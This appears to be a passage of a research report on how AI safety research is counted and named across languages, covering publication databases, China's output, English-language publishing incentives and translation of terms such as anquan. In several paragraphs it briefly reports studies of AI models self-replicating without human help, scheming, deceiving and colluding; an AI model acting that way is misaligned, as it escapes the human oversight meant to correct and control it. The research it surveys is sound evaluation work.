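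ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that about 2 per cent of all AI articles from 2018 to 2023 were about safety. At that rate, 5,057 missing safety articles would imply roughly 250,000 missing AI articles over six years, or 42,000 a year. That total would be higher if Chinese researchers devote less of their AI work to safety, as ETO's data suggests. But that finding also comes from English titles and abstracts, so it would exaggerate the difference if Chinese authors are more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI topics.

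ETO's sources leave out many journals based in China, so articles with English abstracts can go uncounted as well as articles only in Chinese.

The gap is much smaller for recent years than for the whole period. Between 2019 and 2024, American output grew by 66 per cent and Chinese output by 365 per cent. If both grew steadily, the United States published about 2,500 of the counted articles in 2024 and China between 1,850 and 2,150. A few hundred uncounted Chinese articles would then have closed the gap that year. If each country's growth rate had held, China would have overtaken the United States in 2025 even without the uncounted articles. These estimates are uncertain because ETO's data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete.

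Japan's missing articles are a different problem from China's because ETO already has many of the Japanese records. Japanese is the most common language for titles in the corpus after English, at 5 per cent, which would be about 14 million articles. ETO itself describes Chinese as the most common language in academic publishing after English, so the corpus covers China poorly. ETO could classify the Japanese articles without English text if it translated their titles and abstracts, although it considers translating the whole corpus too expensive. Translation would not help with Chinese articles that ETO does not have.

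### Why the American share fell from 40 per cent to 21

ETO has published three sets of figures, and the American share fell sharply each time while China's stayed at 12 per cent. The earliest set is in *The state of global AI safety research*. The table's article counts for the first two periods are calculated from the rounded totals and percentages.

| Period | All articles | United States | China | US share of most-cited | China's share of most-cited |
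|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40%, about 12,000 | 12%, about 3,600 | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30%, about 13,500 | 12%, about 5,400 | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21%, 11,829 | 12%, 6,772 | 30% | 16% |

The number of American articles fell by about 1,700 between the second period and the third. Faster growth in other countries cannot explain this, because it affects only the American share. The two periods share five years and should differ only in that 2024 replaces 2018. American output was growing, so the number should have risen. The data or the method must therefore have changed.

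The most likely cause is an update in August 2025. According to its change log, ETO replaced or revised its data sources, its subject labels and the model that matches authors' affiliations to organisations. If the new version recognises fewer American affiliations, the American total would fall even if American output had not changed. The ranking of institutions also supports this explanation, because it changed considerably between two periods that share five years. Google produced the most AI safety articles in the 2018–2023 analysis, and Tsinghua University was fifth. In the figures for 2019–2024, Carnegie Mellon University is first with 646 articles and Tsinghua is second with 588.

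ETO does not explain the fall from 40 to 21 per cent, and there could be other causes. Its summary of the 2018–2023 figures refers to articles with English titles *and* abstracts, while the documentation requires only one of the two. If the summary was worded precisely, the later count includes more articles with only a title. Either way, the fall is not evidence that American AI safety research has declined.

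### A narrower definition puts Britain second

Searching for the name of the field produces a different ranking of countries. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analyses 608 publications from between 1995 and June 2025, drawn from a Scopus search of titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI". The United States had 227 (37 per cent), Britain 115 (19 per cent), Germany 55 (9 per cent) and China 49 (8 per cent). France had 18 and Japan 10.

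ETO counts 2.7 times as many articles from China as from Britain, but the Scopus search finds 2.3 times as many from Britain as from China. The most likely reason is that many people who do this work do not call it "AI safety". A paper from Hangzhou on images that fool a classifier would probably call its subject "adversarial robustness", which ETO's broad definition includes and the Scopus search does not. The phrase "AI safety" is more common among people close to the English-speaking community that popularised it. One American-based researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, wrote 25 of the 608 publications in the Scopus search, half as many as all of China and more than France.

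Smaller choices about how to group places can also change the ranking. Azmi and colleagues list Hong Kong separately, with 11 publications. Adding these to China's 49 would give up to 60, which would put China ahead of Germany as long as fewer than five of the papers had authors in both China and Hong Kong. In ETO's analysis of papers from 2018 to 2023, China ranks third if Europe is treated as one region.

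| Count | What it includes | United States | China | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Broad definition, English title or abstract | 21% | 12% | 2nd |
| ETO, 2019–2024, most-cited | The same, top tenth by citations each year | 30% | 16% | 2nd |
| ETO, 2018–2023, Europe as one | Broad definition; Europe has 18% | 30% | 12% | 3rd |
| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus | 37% | 8% | 4th |
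| Azmi and colleagues, Hong Kong added to China | The same | 37% | up to 10% | 3rd |

### Counting only frontier research in China

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, uses a much narrower count. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected preprints and papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and kept only those on large models or on AI models for scientific research. It left out military uses and most of what English speakers would call AI security, such as protecting a model's data from theft, although the Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security. It counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before the report came out in May 2024, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

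ETO's figures imply roughly 170 Chinese articles a month in 2024, more than ten times Concordia's count. Most of the difference probably comes from research on smaller models, which Concordia says it excluded to keep its set of papers clearly defined. The exclusion affects some subjects more than others. Concordia found little Chinese research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly because, it says, much of this work uses models too small to qualify.

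More recent figures show rapid growth. Concordia released its 2026 edition on 14 July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the new edition counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten. These figures are second-hand and cover single months, while the 2024 figure of 15 was a six-month average. Conference deadlines can make one month much busier than the next, but timing alone can't explain an increase from 15 to 57.

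Some of the increase may reflect a change in what researchers study. If a laboratory switches from testing small image classifiers to testing large language models, Concordia starts counting its papers, even if it publishes no more on safety than before.

The number of leading research groups on Concordia's list depends heavily on the threshold for inclusion. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, although output had more than doubled, because Concordia began to require each group to have a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers. By 2026 it had grown to 28 groups, according to EconoTimes. It can also be unclear which research counts as Chinese. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a team from the Chinese company ByteDance whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

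Concordia's count covers only one country, so it cannot be used to rank countries. Comparing that country with the United States would require applying the same rules to American papers, including the same judgement about what counts as a substantial contribution.

### What each database can find

Azmi's team searched Scopus, which has little in Chinese. Chowdhury and colleagues found nearly 14 times as many Chinese-language articles on conservation in CNKI as in Scopus. Web of Science is almost entirely in English, while nearly a third of OpenAlex is in other languages. ETO draws on OpenAlex, so it starts with many more articles in other languages than a Scopus search does. But it loses most of that advantage because its models exclude every article without an English title or abstract.

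CNKI's journals, theses, conference papers and news total tens of millions of articles, according to the distributor East View's *Academic Reference* page. East View also sells an English-language platform for research from mainland China. The platform contains over 17 million English abstracts from journals, conference proceedings and theses, and over 2 million full texts, according to East View's *Academic Reference* brochure.

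Those abstracts could help narrow the uncertainty about China. ETO's models need only an English title or abstract, so they could in principle classify the articles without translation. The main obstacle is getting permission to use the data. The result would still leave out articles with no English text, but it would show whether the number of uncounted articles is closer to 500 or 5,000.

In a direct Chinese-language search of CNKI, the usual term for AI safety would also return papers on network security and data protection, many of which fall outside even ETO's definition. "Value alignment" (价值对齐) is more precise, but searching for it would miss papers on robustness and bias, which make up much of ETO's count. The raw number of results would therefore be weak evidence of whether China had closed the gap of 5,057 papers. Native speakers would have to check a sample for relevance, as they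 did for Chowdhury's team, and remove articles that ETO had already counted through their English abstracts.

### Why citation counts repeat the bias

Citations are an unreliable way to correct for a flood of minor papers or for gaps in the count, because ETO counts a citation only if both articles are in its corpus. Suppose a paper from Wuhan has 100 citations, 30 in journals that ETO covers and 70 in Chinese journals that it does not. ETO would record 30 and rank the paper below one from Boston with 40 citations, all in English. A Chinese paper outside the corpus would not be ranked, however many people in China had read it. The language barrier therefore reduces both the number of Chinese papers counted and the citations recorded for those that are included.

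Average citations are also misleading because older articles have had more time to collect citations. American articles in ETO's figures average 48.1 citations and Chinese articles 35.5, but the Chinese articles are newer on average because China's output has grown much faster. A few famous papers also dominate the averages. In each country, the most-cited articles account for about two-thirds of all citations.

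The ranking of most-cited articles compares each article only with others from the same year, so older articles have no advantage. The difference between the countries then almost disappears, with 13.9 per cent of American articles in the top tenth and 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones. The United States has more of the most-cited articles mainly because more of its articles are counted.

That near-equality applies to Chinese research with at least some English text, which is probably not typical of Chinese research as a whole. Authors are likely to choose English for the work they most want foreigners to read, as sponsors of Chinese clinical trials more often published positive results in English. Adding the missing Chinese journals might not make Chinese-language papers look influential. If authors in Chinese journals cite mainly English documents, as Pradier and colleagues found authors elsewhere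 do, the extra citations would go mostly to papers that ETO already counts.

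## Which work is published in English and which stays in the home language

Researchers outside the English-speaking world mostly publish technical work on AI in English, and write for officials, lawyers and the general public in their own language. They choose the language based on who judges their careers and whom they want to persuade. The field of AI safety includes a lot of both kinds of writing.

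### Why technical papers go into English

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading ones, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, take papers in English, so a researcher in Seoul with a new defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) cannot submit it in Korean. The China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing, grades international conferences and journals from A to C and gives NeurIPS and ICML an A. Many Chinese universities use these grades when they hire and promote.

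Citations also give authors a reason to publish in English. Nearly 99 per cent of the references that Pradier and colleagues examined were to English documents, so an author who publishes in another language can expect few citations from abroad. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, note that institutions still widely judge scientists by how many papers they have published in English.

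A group that finds a new way to attack a language model also wants a public date on its result before a rival finds the same thing, and arXiv provides one within days, without waiting for peer review.

### arXiv's English rule

Until February 2026, arXiv accepted papers in other languages as long as they had an English abstract. Its older instructions, *Submissions in Languages Other Than English and Multiple-Language Submissions*, explain that the English abstract made the whole collection searchable. Authors could add a second abstract in their own language, but only if it did not need extended character sets. This allowed abstracts in French but probably ruled out abstracts in Chinese or Japanese.

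On 11 February 2026, arXiv began requiring submissions to be in English or include a full English translation (Feder 2026, Physics Today). Ralph Wijers, the astrophysicist who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave two reasons: moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read, and papers in English reach more people. As a moderator, he spent about 30 seconds on each paper. He said that free translation software and growth in submissions had triggered the decision. Authors may use machine translation if the result is "faithful to the original paper", according to arXiv's announcement, quoted by the language-industry site Slator.

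The announcement drew more than 45 hostile comments within weeks, many from French mathematicians. One critic, writing on the blog idrissi.eu, calls the rule "effectively a soft ban" and objects that the English version has to come first in the file, even when it is a rough machine translation of a precise original. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told Feder that the rule would let arXiv accept many more foreign-language papers, because moderators could check the translations.

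The rule probably makes little difference to AI safety. Across all subjects, about 1 per cent of submissions to arXiv were in languages other than English, or roughly 240 of the 24,000 it received in an average month.

A less publicised change at SSRN, a repository for law and the social sciences, could matter more. Since 1 December 2025, SSRN has refused non-English submissions, even those with an English title or abstract. On its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, SSRN attributes the policy to a sustained rise in submissions and to research integrity problems. A law professor in São Paulo who writes in Portuguese about liability for AI accidents must now produce a full English version or post the article elsewhere. Many scholars in this position will presumably post elsewhere, where foreign readers are less likely to find even the abstract.

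### What writing in English costs

The most detailed figures on the disadvantages of being a non-native English speaker come from environmental science. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). They treated British and Nigerian researchers as native speakers and grouped the rest by their country's average English proficiency, which was moderate for Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine and low for Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal. The figures for reading, writing and rejection compare researchers who had published only one paper in English.

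| | Native speakers | Moderate-English countries | Low-English countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft in English | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk in English | – | 94% | 38% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Reviewers or editors often ask for better English | 3% | 43% | 43% |

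Researchers from countries with weaker English appear to lose less time on writing and talks, but the ranges around these estimates are wide and overlap (7 to 59 per cent for writing in the low-English group), so the difference may not be real. The delays do seem to come from having to use English, because non-native speakers gave shorter times than native speakers did when asked how long the same reading and writing would take in their first language.

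Non-native English speakers stop needing extra time to write in English as they gain experience, but they still need extra time to prepare talks. Among early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers, about 30 per cent often or always stayed away from English-language conferences because of the language barrier, and about half avoided giving talks at them. This is a serious handicap in machine learning, where people meet collaborators and employers at conferences.

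All these figures are based on people's own estimates. So is the one in *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, who thought that writing in English added 97 working hours to a paper. Amano and colleagues surveyed only people who had published in English as first author, so they missed anyone who had tried and given up. On the other hand, a machine learning paper may be easier to write than an ecology paper, since more of its content is in equations, code and tables of results.

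Amano and colleagues also used the same survey to model separately how many papers each person had published in English and how many in any language. According to the coefficients, a British man in conservation biology with a career of average length would have about 12.5 papers, all in English. A Japanese man with the same career would have about 12, of which 8 would be in English. Someone who reads only English would miss a third of the Japanese researcher's papers and might conclude that he was less productive.

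### What AI writing tools change

AI writing tools should give the most help to people who find English hardest. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, SSRN and the biology server bioRxiv between January 2018 and June 2024. They looked for abstracts whose wording resembled AI-written text and treated each author's first such paper as the point when that author adopted the tools. They then compared the author's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had not adopted them.

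Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. On arXiv, it rose by 43 per cent for authors with Asian names working in Asia and by 24 per cent for authors with Caucasian names working in English-speaking countries. The difference between the two groups was larger on bioRxiv and SSRN. On SSRN, the increases were 89 and 46 per cent respectively.

Kusumegi and colleagues note that these are associations. Someone who writes more papers has more chances to produce one that the detector flags, which could make adoption seem to increase output more than it does. Names are also a poor guide to language, since many people with Chinese names grew up speaking English. The comparison of output left out the core fields of AI to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results.

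A second study found a similar but weaker pattern in medicine. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in over two million biomedical papers was AI-generated. The share rose from 4 to 20 per cent in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 6 to 17 per cent in papers from English-speaking ones. The paper's headline growth rates of 400 and 183 per cent exaggerate the contrast, because after adjustment for other factors the extra rise in non-English-speaking countries was only about 2 percentage points. Still, among scientists whose use of AI grew most, the difference in output between English-speaking and other countries was no longer statistically significant.

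Neither study measured how the tools change output in machine learning, but computer scientists seem to have adopted them faster than most. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, examined 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*, a press summary of what appears to be the same study, reports an increase of 22 per cent for computer science and at most 9 per cent for mathematics. It also reports higher use in countries with fewer English speakers. All this data is from 2024 or earlier, and the tools have improved a lot since, so the effects are probably larger now.

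Publishing more papers in English may not bring more ideas to English readers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes the growth partly to AI tools. A good paper from Wuhan that would once have appeared only in Chinese may now appear in English but be easy to overlook among twice as many others. Polished prose also no longer helps readers choose. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to get through peer review, while the reverse was true of papers written without AI. They found the same pattern in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. They worry that editors will instead rely more on famous names and institutions. That would hurt many of the authors whom the tools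 had helped.

### What keeps work in the home language

Governments, above all China's, have tried to reduce the incentive to publish in English. In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities and institutes to stop judging people by how many papers they had in the Science Citation Index, most of which is in English. The science ministry asked researchers to submit a few representative papers instead, and said at least a third should, in principle, come from journals published in China.

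Researchers can satisfy the rule without writing in Chinese, because many of the most prestigious journals published in China are in English. The ministry also counted talks at top international conferences as high-quality work, so a machine learning researcher in Beijing still has good reason to aim for NeurIPS. The rule does give professors of law or public administration a new reason to stay with Chinese journals.

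Grant proposals also often stay in the home language. Applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation of China write their proposals in Chinese, and most applicants for Japan's main research grants write in Japanese. A plan for an AI safety project can therefore exist in Japanese for years before the project's first English paper.

Work stays in the home language mainly because of its readers. An official in Berlin drafting guidance on AI in hospitals wants German text she can quote to colleagues, and a Chinese court has no use for a commentary in English. Authors who write for such readers would gain little from an English version, however cheap it was to produce.

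### The usual language of each type of work

Technical papers are nearly always in English. The main exceptions are student theses and papers in local engineering journals. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai posted a paper in English, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which reported that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help. English-speaking researchers were arguing about it within weeks.

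*Standards* appear in the language of the body that issues them. International AI standards come out in English, but China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is in Chinese. Foreign firms that offer such services in China have to understand it, so they have a commercial reason to get it translated.

The language of *think-tank reports* depends on the intended reader, even within one city. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, wrote *The State of AI Safety in China* in English for foreigners. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute in the same city, publishes its blue books on AI governance in Chinese for officials and companies. Japan's AI Safety Institute issued its guide to evaluating AI safety in both Japanese and English.

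*Legal writing* is mostly in the home language because the law itself is. In March 2024 a group of Chinese legal scholars published a complete draft AI law for China in Chinese, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it into English. Commentary on such drafts in Chinese law journals is seldom translated.

Philosophers who want to take part in English-language debates write in English, while others write for readers in their own country. Zhao Tingyang, one of China's best-known philosophers, for example, published a 2018 essay on near-term and long-term worries about AI in the Chinese journal *Philosophical Trends*.

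Popular books and essays are almost always in the home language, since their readers are the general public. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) for a French audience. In it, he attacks the idea that machines will soon outgrow human control.

English readers are therefore most likely to miss law, policy advice and public argument, the work that depends most on local facts.

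### The case that little technical work is missed

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is the best evidence for the view that English readers miss little technical work. In July 2025 it posted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an English report that tested leading Chinese and Western models for seven dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

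All seven had English counterparts. OpenAI's safety framework already tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The London organisation Apollo Research had tested models for scheming in December 2024, and the British government's AI Security Institute had published tests of self-replication in April 2025. In a February 2025 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed collusion, the least familiar of the seven, as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail.

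The findings were also familiar. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and put none in the red. It put most in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. It could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons.

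A reader who knew only Western evaluations would have learned from the report how particular Chinese models scored, but not about any new kind of danger. The report was also in English. These facts and the incentives to publish in English make it unlikely that a major technical result on frontier models exists only in Chinese.

This is still only one report, and it comes from a laboratory that wants foreign readers, so it is more likely than most to use categories that foreigners know. That makes it weak evidence about work that Chinese groups never meant for foreign readers. The laboratory also developed the framework behind the tests with Concordia AI, which follows Western safety policy closely.

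### Does English change the questions?

A critic could argue that authors who need English-speaking reviewers to approve their work may choose questions those reviewers already recognise. English readers would then find nothing missing from the papers, because the authors had dropped the unfamiliar questions before they started writing.

*The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) describes this happening in Spanish sociology. Papers that reach high-impact English journals tend to use abstract models or American data, while papers on local labour law, family care for the elderly and the employment of immigrants appear in Spanish. The same pattern fits the differences in subject that Konno's team found between Japanese and English ecology, and that Vu's team found between Vietnamese and English studies of heat at work.

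None of this proves that reviewers change what authors study. Authors may send each paper to the readers who need it, so that the questions still appear in the home language and a translator could recover them. Showing that English changes the questions would require evidence that the same people dropped or reframed a topic to publish in English. For AI safety, such evidence is indirect at best. Amano and colleagues asked about rejections for poor English, but not about rejections for an unfamiliar subject.

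The Shanghai report is consistent with either account. It may test for the same dangers as Western laboratories because similar models pose similar dangers everywhere, or because its list was borrowed from the West. The Chinese national standard puts violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks, and none of the seven dangers in the report is similar. The two documents would probably differ in any language, though, because the standard regulates products for the Chinese public and the report is about catastrophes.

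A fairer comparison would use groups that write about the same models in both languages. If a laboratory regularly raised problems in its Chinese papers that it left out of its English ones, that would be good evidence that English reviewers, or the authors' expectations of them, were narrowing what the English papers covered. Cheap AI writing tools could make any such narrowing worse, because more authors could write for English reviewers from the start.

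## How "safety" and "alignment" change meaning across languages

The usual Chinese name for AI safety, 人工智能安全, has a wider meaning than the English term, so even a complete translation can mislead readers. The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, *anquan* (安全), mean both safety and security. In English, a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is a safety problem and a thief who copies the model is a security problem, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. The word also covers national security and "content security", which in practice means keeping material the Communist Party objects to out of public view. A translator has to pick an English word each time, or write "safety/security" and leave the choice to the reader.

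Chinese official bodies vary between "safety" and "security" in their English documents. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), in which a paragraph on "AI safety risks" leads into a section headed "Safety and security risks". A national standard that the committee issued seven months later has "security" in its English title. Academics face the same choice. *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Qi and Fang, 2025) uses "safety".

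### A standard with 31 risks

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 covers chatbots and other generative AI services for the Chinese public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 with the English title *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* on its cover. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in May 2026 and changed "security" to "safety". A translator's note explains that the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

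Even a careful translator cannot use the same English word for *anquan* (安全) throughout. In CSET's translation of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), it is usually "safety", but it becomes "security" for audits of computer code and "safety and security" for the risks that data labellers must learn to identify. The introduction mentions two companion standards whose Chinese titles both end in 安全规范, which CSET translates as "Safety Specifications" in one and "Security Specifications" in the other. CSET's separate translation of a draft of the second standard is titled *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, so anyone who searched for the exact English title given in the introduction could miss it.

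Neither English word conveys what the standard covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups and suggests a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last column gives the totals of these minimums.

| Group | Risks | Example | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by region, occupation or health | 450 |
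| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's physical or mental health | 140 |
| Failure in high-stakes services | 2 | Badly inaccurate medical information | 40 |

The minimums come to 1,130 questions, and the whole question bank should have at least 2,000, so companies can choose what most of the remaining 870 cover. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. In a second test, the model must refuse 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, drawn from at least the first two groups. In a third, it must refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions on these subjects.

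The first group is only partly censorship. It begins with subversion of the state and harm to the national image, but it also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which Western companies filter too. None of the 31 risks is loss of control. An English reader might expect "safety requirements" to include tests for help with biological weapons, and "security requirements" to include defences against hackers. The standard has some rules on hacking, such as checks for backdoors in a model, but most of its testing is about what the chatbot says.

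The standard's own English version translates 安全性数据标注 as "security data annotation", which sounds like a cybersecurity task such as labelling computer viruses. The Chinese term means labelling examples that teach a model to give acceptable answers, so CSET's translation, "safety data annotation", is much clearer.

### What a search finds and a count includes

Cybersecurity papers would clutter a CNKI search for 人工智能安全, which would also return writing on content control. Often the same document covers both subjects. The standard's cover carries the international classification code for IT security, so a library catalogue would put it near standards on encryption. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, found a similar mixture in a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance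 Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the report's topics, which include jailbreaks, black-market chatbots, failures of value alignment and a news platform that blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content.

Searching for narrower terms, such as 失控 ("loss of control") or 生存风险 ("existential risk"), would exclude most cybersecurity papers, but it would also miss papers that discuss such dangers only under the general term *anquan*.

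Counts of AI safety papers depend on how the counter separates safety from security. Concordia AI left most security work out of its count for *The State of AI Safety in China*, but included work on adversarial attacks on models and the use of AI for cyberattacks, although both could count as security. Concordia also found that several industry associations had set up projects on AI *anquan*, mostly about content and data. A list of Chinese industry bodies working on "AI safety" could have several entries or almost none, depending on whether such projects counted.

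A project's contents can also change while its name stays the same, and a count of Chinese safety benchmarks would not show the change. According to Ding, CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for language models, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

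### Policies that look stronger or weaker than they are

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, thinks the shared phrase makes the two sides look closer than they are. He points out that ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, so they knew that *anquan* included political control.

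Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots in English about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised government policy, while Alibaba's suggested some but kept to the official line. The answers are good evidence that the companies follow the content rules but weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company that censors its chatbot may also test whether it helps people make nerve gas.

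Judging China by the standard alone would be the opposite mistake. TC260 was also responsible for the second version of the framework, released in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that this version showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual focus on content. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told readers of the internet regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The 31-risk standard lists a Wang Yingchun, probably the same person, among its main drafters, so people like him can treat censorship and human survival as one subject with one name.

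English headlines can obscure the fact that the framework covers safety as well as security. Its official English title includes "Safety", as does Geopolitechs' headline, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But another website used the headline *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, which a reader interested in catastrophic risk might skip, assuming the article was about hacking. That article begins with the words "ChatGPT said", so a chatbot probably wrote it. Fluent machine translation does not solve the problem if it gives one meaning without indicating that another was possible.

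### Two names for one association

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes debuted publicly in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

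Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the English name puts safety first to emphasise it to foreigners, while the Chinese name keeps development first for readers at home. The word "association" may also have been meant to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The English name seems not to have been final even at the launch, since Fu Ying, the former diplomat who championed the body, called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article that month.

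The Chinese order may be less deliberate than it looks, because "development and *anquan*" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics, always in that order. Official translators normally render it as "development and security". A Chinese official would probably recognize the slogan in the association's name, while a British official would think of their own safety institute. But someone must have chosen the English order, because a literal translation was available. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had shown a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that read "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

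The association shared a statement in Paris in English and Chinese, and the two versions have similar differences. The English version mostly uses "safety" but switches to "security" for international research networks, while the Chinese version uses *anquan* throughout. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems (进行预警). A threshold is a firmer commitment because someone has to decide in advance what counts as crossing it, so the proposal would seem slightly stronger to English readers than to Chinese readers.

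### Alignment and control in Chinese

The Chinese word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), causes less trouble. It literally means "lining up", as with text against a margin. The technical meaning came into Chinese from English along with the research, so the two terms match well.

Translating back into English is riskier, because English speakers also use "alignment" for agreement between governments. The Paris statement has "strategic alignment" where the Chinese has 战略对接, a diplomatic phrase that literally suggests docking and has nothing to do with training AI systems. Small translation choices can also change how serious a problem sounds. Ding translates 价值对齐失效 as "value alignment lapses", but engineers use 失效 for a part that has stopped working, so "failure" would be closer.

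Even when two languages have equivalent words for "alignment", the values that models are expected to align with can differ. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, which Concordia describes, tests models for harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony. A model could score well on FLAMES but lower on an alignment test developed in California.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has a wider range of meanings. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes two uses of it from the framework. One refers to keeping AI under human control so that it does not threaten humanity's survival, and the other to the "controllability" of generated content, which a company achieves with filters. In Chinese industrial policy, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") usually means that a technology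 does not depend on foreign suppliers. A promise of "controllable AI" could therefore refer to human control of AI, censorship of a chatbot's output or the use of Chinese chips.

The Tsinghua glossary reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control (失控) for AI. It proposes that a system is out of control if it fails to operate as humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so a delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address would qualify even if its owner could switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a much narrower definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The glossary also uses 失控 for the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knowledge to terrorists, which English speakers would call proliferation or misuse.

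### German, French and Japanese

German and French writers have a similar problem distinguishing safety from security, although French has two words to choose from. Japanese writers can distinguish them more easily because Japanese has borrowed both words from English.

| Term | Literal sense | Usual English | What can shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety or security | Either | Political content may come under "safety" |
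| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Lining up | Alignment | Whose values the system should follow |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | Able to be controlled | Controllable | Who controls what |
| *Sicherheit* | Safety, security or certainty | Either | Accidents and attacks merge |
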